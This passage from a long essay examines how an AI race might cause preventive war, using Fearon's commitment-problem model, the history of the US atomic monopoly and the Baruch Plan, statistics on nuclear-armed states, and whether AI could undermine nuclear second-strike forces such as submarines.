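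For governments that care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition for war simplifies to Δ(1 − *f*) > *f*, where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning and *f* is the share of the prize that war would permanently destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. War requires a larger fall here than in the worked example, because here the declining side can keep whatever peace saves, whereas in the example the rising side gets it.

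In the last row of the table, the leader would almost certainly win a war, but it accepts its decline because the war would use up nine years' worth of the prize. This leader would fight only if the cost were below 8. The laggard in the second row also stands to lose 40 points, but it would fight only if the cost were below 4, because it is less likely to win.

Second-strike capability keeps the peace in this model by raising *c*. A capability shift is therefore most dangerous if the new technology also reduces the losses an attacker would suffer, or if governments think it does.

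### Restoring a balance is also a shift in power

The leader in the first row ends up with even odds, which is the goal of restoring a balance. An even balance can be stable once it exists, but a coalition that tries to help the laggard catch up within a year gives the leader a reason to attack before that help arrives.

With either response, most of the danger lies in the transition. If the leader is left alone, a similar risk comes earlier, because the laggard may attack before the lead opens up. Once the laggard's chance of winning has dropped to 0.1, it has nothing to gain from a war. In this model, a monopoly that arrived before anybody noticed would therefore be peaceful, however bad the terms for the losing side.

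A slower pace reduces the danger, and so does compensation. In the past, European states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains, which in Fearon's reading weakened the case for a preventive war against them. A rising state may even do better by limiting its own new strength. But the compensation has to last. In the example, no gift made this year can be worth more than 1, while the leader stands to lose much more than that in later years. If an AI latecomer wants to reassure the leader, a lasting limit on what it can build would be worth more than a one-off payment or a pledge of goodwill.

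Compensation can also backfire if it makes the recipient stronger. In 1939 Joseph Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. According to Powell, two sides can keep making small concessions without fighting if each one only slightly changes the odds of winning a war. Bargaining may break down over something like a mountain pass, which changes the odds all at once, although in Powell's preferred version of the model the change has to be fairly large.

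Some ways of sharing AI shift power more suddenly than others. A leader can expand a rival's access to computing power in small steps, but if it gives the rival a copy of a model's trained parameters, it transfers most of the model's capability at once.

### How often has this caused wars?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious, even about 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it support the Balkan Slavs more aggressively and so threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once its army was stronger. Still, the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. The preventive motive made them more willing to gamble, but the war probably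 needed other causes as well.

A shift in power doesn't always lead to war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, although some Americans urged it to. The idea persisted after that. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to the Secretary of State that the cost of staying permanently ready to retaliate might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a different mechanism, which can operate without any shift in power. If deterring a rival forever costs more than a war to remove it, war may look like the better choice. A balance that both sides can maintain only by racing indefinitely would have this weakness.

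### When nobody is sure that a shift is under way

In the worked example, both sides can see the shift coming. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, drops that assumption. They pointed out that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to build weapons, not from economic growth. If rivals could see every such decision, the threat of preventive war would deter it and peace would hold. But a state that can hide its programme may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret, and because its rivals know this, they may attack on thin evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. They also found that states are more likely to launch preventive wars against countries that aren't arming when such wars are more effective.

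A rough extension of the worked example shows how little evidence of a coming shift might be enough to make a leader attack. Suppose the leader with a 0.9 chance of winning and a war cost of 2 doesn't know whether its rival is about to catch up. Its position next year will be worth 3 if the rival is, and still 7 if not. Let *r* be the probability that the shift is real. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (7 − 4*r*), which is less than the 7 the leader expects from attacking now when *r* exceeds one in twelve. With a war cost of 7, the leader would attack only if it thought *r* was above 44 per cent.

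Uncertainty about a rival's goals can be easier to handle than uncertainty about its weapons. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state has hostile aims. If the declining state adopts limited containment, short of war, the rising state gains less by faking friendliness, so its friendly acts become better evidence of its aims. In the model, this evidence is enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. War is rational only if the declining state knows that the two sides' goals conflict. The worked example assumes that it does know this. If the model is right, a well-meaning AI leader has some reason to welcome limited checks on its power, because they make its good behaviour more believable.

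### Would states go to war over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines three scenarios for a war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack in order to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

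The worked example gives the same ordering, since the leader was willing to accept twice the losses from a war that the laggard was. This holds only because the example assumes the monopolist has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and no AI monopoly has yet given anyone such odds against a nuclear-armed rival.

According to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the RAND researchers thought an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first to get it will keep those gains. In the model, explosive growth makes winning more valuable, a military advantage makes the loser's odds in a war fall more steeply, and lasting gains mean the loser can't wait for a better moment. A leader who doubts any of these has a much weaker case for war.

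There are reasons to expect such doubts. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American breakthrough might take China by surprise, leaving it no time to start a preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, says it is hard to imagine having intelligence about a rival's AI reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. It also rejects the plan of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) to deter bids for AI dominance with threats of sabotage.

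The lack of a threshold can also increase the danger, because any new model might look like the decisive one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an unfounded fear of a disarming first strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis.

Governments may not distinguish a company's breakthrough from a state's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's AI company DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A private laboratory could therefore set off a preventive crisis that its own government neither planned nor expected.

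Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use an AI lead to threaten other countries' survival. They call one obstacle the "power shift problem". A country's restraint today is weak evidence of what it will do once it faces far fewer constraints, since even an aggressive government would behave well until it had the advantage. Penalties for breaking the promise may not help either, because a sum that is enormous now could be trivial after AI-driven growth. The worked example has the same difficulty, because only something that changes the payoffs from next year onwards can prevent the war.

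They still conclude that partial reassurance might be enough to keep a real rival from attacking. The rival wouldn't be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance needs to last only until then.

The low estimate from Burdette and Demelash seems reasonable if few leaders expect AI to overturn the military balance, but those beliefs can change. By October 2026, President Donald Trump had said that whoever wins AI wins, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, though they saw no sign yet that China was bent on racing to superintelligence. Import AI describes a dilemma for government advisers, since telling leaders how powerful AI may become could create the beliefs that make an attack more likely, while keeping quiet would leave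 leaders unprepared.

### Would faster development be safer?

If uncertainty is the main danger, it may be better to get through the uncertain period quickly. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or where their limits lie. The comparison is with the early nuclear age and its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Faster development would shorten this period, and AGI might then calm later crises by forecasting the effects of, say, a blockade or sanctions and showing each side how the other was likely to interpret them.

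Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous because competing developers cut corners on safety. The editors add that competition may make openness less likely.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed. Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies can follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Kreps accepts that a state seeking a temporary edge might hide its work and leave a more open rival at a disadvantage, and that governments might trust AGI forecasts too much. Kreps also estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade and a few think it already exists.

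The commitment problem is a serious objection to the case for faster development. The two sides in Fearon's model have no uncertainty to resolve, and they fight partly because they agree about how power is changing. With better information, a leader about to lose its monopoly would only learn how long it had left to strike. Faster development also compresses the same shift into fewer years, which in the worked example turned a peaceful twenty-year decline into a war.

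The case for openness is much stronger, and Debs and Monteiro's result supports it. Rivals can deter a programme they can see, and a state without one can show that it has none. Openness doesn't require anyone to move faster, since a government could publish its test results and its use of computing power while developing AI at whatever pace it thought safe.

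## What happened when one country alone had the atomic bomb?

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 29 August 1949. For four years, no rival could retaliate in kind against an American atomic attack. The United States offered to put the bomb under international control, which would have restored a balance by agreement. When the talks failed, everyone else had to rely on the American government to hold the weapon without misusing it.

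### Bohr's plea for openness

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British-American bomb project, wanted Britain and the United States to approach the Soviet Union while all three were still allies. In a July 1944 memorandum, which he quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that a temporary advantage, however great, might matter less than a "perpetual menace to human security". In March 1945 he added that simpler production methods would soon bring the bomb within reach of any large industrial country. He argued that safety from secret programmes would then require free access to scientific information and international control of every major technical enterprise, military or civilian.

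President Franklin Roosevelt listened sympathetically, according to CERN Courier, but British Prime Minister Winston Churchill angrily rejected the idea. Churchill's view prevailed in September 1944, when the two leaders turned down the suggestion of telling the world, insisted on the utmost secrecy and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal*, 1944). They also agreed that their countries would continue to collaborate fully after the war, but Congress ended that collaboration in 1946.

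Nobody knows whether Joseph Stalin would have responded to an early offer, and Bohr's terms would have required him to open up one of the most closed countries in the world. But Soviet agents were already inside the project, so telling Stalin that it existed would have given away almost nothing.

### An authority to own the dangerous plants

In early 1946 Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee on international control of atomic energy. It relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal. The board's physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had headed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, was the most detailed plan yet made for restoring a balance after a shift in capability.

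The board proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all uranium mines and all plants that could make bomb material. It rejected a simple ban backed by inspectors because some reactors make both power and plutonium, so an inspector at a nationally owned reactor would have to work out what its owner intended. Under the board's plan, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules whatever their reason, and an inspector would only have to find the mine. The Authority would also do its own research, because inspectors who did none would soon know less than the people they inspected.

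Countries and companies could still do the safer work. This included medical research, small reactors and power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel, which contained additives meant to make it useless for bombs. The board estimated that a country diverting fuel from one such power station would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. The board therefore wanted to spread them around the world, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs and not be at a disadvantage. At the time, all the important plants were in the United States. The board wrote that other nations had only "the security that resides in our own peaceful purposes", unless they built bombs in secret.

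The board expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years even without sharing, so sharing would only speed up the loss. The handover would be gradual, with the United States disclosing some theory early and keeping its bombs and factories until later stages. This protected the United States if others cheated, but the Soviet Union would have to accept controls first and trust the Americans to give up their bombs afterwards, which is a commitment problem.

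### Why Moscow refused the Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Acheson's group had left enforcement out of the plan to avoid suggesting mistrust. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes at the United Nations, so the veto was its main protection.

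Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb first and then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each government was asking the other to trust it during the transition.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin that show he followed the talks on the plan closely. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. But in November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies, because the Soviet position looked weak without one. These bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

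The United Nations commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect. The commission later rejected a 1947 Soviet proposal. A scientist who had advised the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that this proposal closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries eventually joined.

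Baruch's stand on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, but a softer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his. American officials considered no concessions on the plan as a whole. They had sent most of their army home and saw the bomb as their answer to Soviet troops in Europe.

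### Calls for an ultimatum or a preventive war

Once the talks had failed, some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. One of them was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. In a letter of 5 May 1948, he proposed that all countries favouring international control should form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it admitted inspectors (Russell, 1948). He expected that a war would begin with Soviet troops overrunning western Europe and that the first atomic bombs would have to fall there, but he still thought "war would be worth while".

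*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends Russell on the ground that he proposed a conditional threat to prevent war, not an immediate attack. The Soviet Union could have avoided war by complying, but Russell wrote in a letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Issuing an ultimatum that one expects to be rejected is close to deciding to fight. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell replied, as The Spectator (1996) quotes him, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he preferred to start one without the Soviet Union and keep inviting it to join.

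Russell's letter also shows how badly informed people could be about how long the monopoly would last. Professional strategists had advised him that the West should wait a few years, because it would then be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than sixteen months after the letter.

American officers made similar proposals in more guarded language. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the report of a board that studied the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. In December 1947 the board concluded that the United States must be ready to take the offensive "before a potential enemy can inflict significant damage upon us". The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs so that he would notice them.

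General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first is defence. By this reasoning, almost any rival's arms programme could justify an attack. In 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterwards, Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post.

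Anderson and Matthews both spoke out a year after the monopoly ended. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) helps explain the timing. The asset was the American nuclear advantage, which was losing value every year. Trachtenberg found that talk of preventive war reached well beyond a few generals and lasted until about 1954, while officials watched the Soviet arsenal grow and worried about what would happen when the advantage was gone. This fits the commitment-problem account of war.

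### Why Washington did not attack

The United States had very few bombs. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 and preferably 466, but the country had enough material for only one or two, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. In April 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) puts the total at about 50 in mid-1948, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one.

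Hardly anyone knew how small the stockpile was. Senator Brien McMahon had written the law that governed the bomb and had just become chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy. Yet in January 1949 he said he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). People who publicly urged an ultimatum were therefore guessing at what the United States could do if the Soviet Union refused.

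Military planners who knew the figures were not confident of a quick victory. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, examined an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile, it found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even unite people behind their government. The historian David Holloway adds that the Joint Chiefs included the report's main conclusion, that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union, in their emergency war plan. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have occupied much of western Europe. The United States of 1948 was therefore more like the leader in the worked example that accepts its decline because war would be too damaging.

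Truman also disliked the bomb. Wellerstein (2025) relies largely on the diary of Lilienthal, who by then chaired the civilian commission that held the weapons. At a meeting in July 1948, weeks after the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, the Secretary of Defense asked Truman to hand the bombs over to the armed forces. Truman said that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

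Truman's memoirs also reject preventive war, but Gentile warns that Truman read later ideas about deterrence back into these years. The diary is better evidence because Lilienthal wrote it at the time, but it doesn't show that Truman would never have used the bomb. In September 1948 Truman told military leaders he prayed he would never have to make that decision, but would make it if necessary. That month he tacitly approved a policy paper that left the choice to the president alone and avoided any hint that the United States might hold back, because such a hint might encourage Soviet aggression.

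The monopoly ended without an atomic attack on the Soviet Union, but the United States was both reluctant to use the bomb and poorly armed. We can't tell whether Truman's scruples would have prevented an attack if he had had 500 bombs and a plan his generals expected to work. The monopoly also did not let the United States dominate. It did not stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of Berlin, which ended in May 1949 after the Western powers had supplied the city by air.

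### Theodore Hall and the objection that he armed Stalin

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviet Union in late 1944. More than fifty years later, he said in a written statement that he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war, and had meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed (Los Angeles Times, *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*). According to The Nation, by the summer of 1944, with the German army retreating, Hall feared that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union.

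The Soviet account from 1944 has a different emphasis. According to Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, Hall's contact, Sergei Kurnakov, reported him as saying that only the Soviet Union could be entrusted with such a weapon. That is an argument for relying on Stalin alone to hold the bomb. Kurnakov may have been telling his superiors what they wanted to hear, and Hall had decades to find a better reason. But Kurnakov also reported that Hall accepted nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, which is closer to Hall's later statement.

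Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who published Hall's statement in their book *Bombshell*, credit him as the first to pass on the principle of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. Historians would name either Hall or his colleague Klaus Fuchs as the most important Soviet nuclear spy, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. The first Soviet bomb copied the American design, but Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, the spies together shortened the monopoly by two or three years, and Hall alone by less, since Fuchs supplied much of the same information.

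In ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), Dave Lindorff, who wrote a book about Hall, goes much further and argues that the United States would have destroyed the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb. The United States had a monopoly for four years and didn't do this, which is evidence against his claim. A more careful version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Without the spies, the monopoly might have lasted into 1951, when the United States had more than 400 bombs and was fighting in Korea. With more bombs and a war under way, Truman could have acted differently than he did in 1948.

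The obvious objection is that Hall helped arm Stalin, who had sent millions of people to prison camps and was imposing communist governments on eastern Europe. There is some evidence that the bomb made Stalin bolder. Kathryn Weathersby's *"Should We Fear This?"* (2002) quotes a Soviet record of his talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in April 1950, when they were planning the invasion of South Korea. Stalin thought the Americans were reluctant to interfere, and he gave the new Soviet bomb as one reason. The communist victory in China also encouraged him, so he might have approved the invasion without the bomb.

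Hall's argument about monopoly requires only that Stalin could be deterred, not that he could be trusted. Stalin never attacked the United States or western Europe. But deterrence did not protect South Koreans when the North invaded in June 1950, and the war killed more than a million people.

### A new race, then two crises

After the Soviet test, Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb rather than settle for a balance. *Atomic Shield*, by Hewlett and Duncan, dates his decision to 31 January 1950. The new weapon could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and leading American scientists bitterly opposed it. Truman felt he could not let the Soviet Union get there first, according to Weapons and Warfare. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, but its new lead lasted only nine months, until the Soviet Union tested a smaller one of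 its own.

Truman's advisers had also drafted a plan for a general military build-up, known as NSC-68. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* recounts that the government had not formally approved the plan when North Korea invaded the South. An enormous build-up followed the invasion. Trachtenberg argues that the build-up changed American behavior. In late 1950, after China entered the war, American leaders avoided a wider conflict because they thought they were too weak to risk one. By 1953 they felt stronger and were more willing to escalate, with atomic weapons if necessary.

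*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the American official Paul Nitze, calls Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 the only two genuine nuclear crises of the Cold War. Both came more than a decade after the American monopoly ended. The United States and the Soviet Union had also been in a dispute over Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, but it did not become a crisis of that kind.

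The Soviet Union secretly installed missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. After a thirteen-day crisis, it agreed to remove them in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

### Was it parity or luck?

In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory. The United States had several times as many, as well as a much larger bomber force, and the two sides did not reach rough parity until around 1970. Even so, no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe, according to the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026). The chance that a few Soviet weapons would get through restrained Washington in 1962, and the Soviet Union did not need an equal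 arsenal to pose that risk.

Luck mattered as well. On the most dangerous day of the Cuban crisis, Soviet officers on the island shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo until another officer talked him out of it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war. Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan later debated how long such luck could last as more states got the bomb.

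The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is only limited evidence of how safe the balance has been. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through the next 77 years without a nuclear war would be 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent. A high yearly risk is therefore unlikely, but a balance that fails about once a century could easily have lasted this long.

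The monopoly provides even less evidence because it lasted only four years. Even if the yearly risk of an American atomic attack had been 20 per cent, there would have been a 41 per cent chance of no attack in that time.

### What the statistics say about nuclear-armed pairs

Political scientists have also compared many pairs of states. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, and that the odds of war fell sharply when both did. This seemed to strongly support restoring a balance, but Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and found much less support for it.

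| | Rauchhaus | Bell and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| **One state has nuclear weapons: war** | More likely | No more likely |
| **One state has them: low-level conflict** | More likely | More likely |
| **Both states have them: war** | Far less likely | Not significantly less likely |
| **Both states have them: low-level conflict** | More risk-taking | No significant difference |

The earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2013) traced that figure to a computational error. They also pointed out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other. Many are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous.

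The figure should have looked suspicious even before anyone found the error. If ordinary pairs of states fight one war in every 10,000 years of observation, and researchers have 1,000 such years for nuclear-armed pairs, they should expect a tenth of a war at the same rate. If they find none, they have learned almost nothing, but a statistical model can fit the zero by pushing the estimated risk ever closer to zero, which makes the supposed benefit arbitrarily large.

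The same shortage of cases limits Bell and Miller's result. "Not significantly less likely" means only that they could not detect an effect, so nuclear weapons may still have one. Nuclear-armed pairs do sometimes fight. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil a year later, although the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) credits deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war between them since then.

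Both analyses agree that conflict below the level of war is more common when only one side has the bomb. Bell and Miller argue that this is because new nuclear powers widen their interests and get into disputes with states they had not fought before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) challenges this, using different methods under which the emboldening effect was no longer robust. Nuclear-armed states were still less likely to be the targets of military disputes, which gives a state without nuclear weapons a reason to want them, whatever the effect on everyone else.

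Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies reached mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflicts, in which states fight through others. They found such conflicts significantly more common between two nuclear-armed states. If so, some of the violence that a balance prevents between its members may occur in other countries instead.

The period before a balance exists may be riskier than either monopoly or parity. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) found that possessing nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but that states with weapons programmes were more prone to crises.

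### Would a stronger China be stabilising?

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, applied the nuclear precedent to AI in a June 2026 conversation, transcribed in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. He argued that mutual deterrence had prevented war between the superpowers, and that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI "might be even a stabilizing thing". His evidence was that the United States dropped the only atomic bombs ever used in war while it had a monopoly, and that using the bomb became too risky once other countries had it.

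The two bombings of Japan are a single case, since they came three days apart at the end of a world war. Historians now agree that Truman was thinking mainly of ending that war, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Truman would surely have hesitated if Japan had been able to destroy an American city in return, so the mechanism Mallaby describes is plausible. But the United States kept its monopoly for four more years and dropped no more bombs, even during the Berlin blockade.

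Parity can't explain all the restraint after 1949 either. Nuclear-armed states have fought many wars against countries that lacked the bomb, and they didn't use it even in the wars they lost. The United States did not use it in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Some of their opponents had nuclear-armed supporters, but Argentina had none when it fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Moral revulsion, fear of setting a precedent and the bomb's limited usefulness on a battlefield must account for some of this restraint.

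Unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, China already has nuclear weapons that can reach the United States. An American lead in AI would recreate the conditions of the atomic monopoly only if it took away China's ability to retaliate. Better Chinese AI would help keep the peace only if it protected that ability, which a model that merely matched American ones at writing software would not do.

Mallaby's proposal is more modest than his nuclear analogy. He said he was happy for the United States to stay ahead, and he thought China was only about eight months behind. He worried more about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To get China's help in preventing that, he would be willing to loosen the American limits on selling it advanced chips. This limited concession is less likely to provoke a preventive attack than a sudden jump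 to parity, and the case for it doesn't depend on whether parity kept the peace in the Cold War.

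## How large and how lasting an advantage can AI give one side?

Whether an AI lead could take away other countries' ability to retaliate depends on what the leader can do with its AI and how long it has before others catch up. A lead in translating novels wouldn't threaten anyone even if it lasted ten years, but a week might be long enough to win a war if the leader could use its AI to disable enemy missiles.

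### Dominance below the nuclear level

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Their examples include new kinds of drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would be decisive because it would also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving rivals at the holder's mercy. They think superintelligence could produce such a monopoly by speeding up all later military invention, and they compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

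Unlike the Aztecs, a weaker state with nuclear weapons can retaliate against an invader's cities. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite safe from invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded it to stop building them. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a dispute between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AI could make one side stronger, but the other might still accept more risk if it cared more about the outcome.

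Subnuclear dominance would matter most in disputes where the weaker side isn't willing to risk nuclear war. A government that has lost its power grid to a cyberattack still has its nuclear missiles, but firing them would bring destruction on its own cities, so its threat to fire them is hard to believe. A state without nuclear weapons can't make that threat.

Fearon accepts that the first army to use AI well may be able to seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon's biggest concession is that if one side could clear every hacker out of its own systems while disabling the other's communications and sensors, its conventional forces would be much more powerful, at least in the short run. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

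### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find every mobile launcher on land and create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide.

*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), considers the case of submarines. If AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deploys, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

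Superconducting sensors are one possible way to find submarines, because they can detect the very small disturbances a metal hull causes in the surrounding magnetic field. But today's superconductors need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI has begun to help scientists look for materials that work at higher temperatures, although nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

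The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and even a real discovery would not by itself provide a working network of sensors across the oceans. An attacker would also need very high reliability. If a rival has 100 weapons that could strike back, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it destroys all 100 only 37 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it needs a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each.

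Fearon similarly argues that a disarming strike depends on a vast amount of hardware working as intended, and that nobody can test it under real conditions beforehand. AI could improve the simulations, but it would be hard to tell whether their forecasts were accurate. The defender can also make a strike harder by adding decoys, or by moving missile submarines into large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces can't reach them.

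The chances may not be independent, though. If one new kind of sensor worked against every submarine, they would all become vulnerable together. A country that also keeps missiles on trucks and aircraft has some protection against this, but Britain relies entirely on four submarines.

### Missile defence and attacks on command systems

A leader that couldn't find every weapon might try to shoot down the ones it missed. Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike. A rival can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably or simply fire more of them. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A desperate government might even smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory in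 advance.

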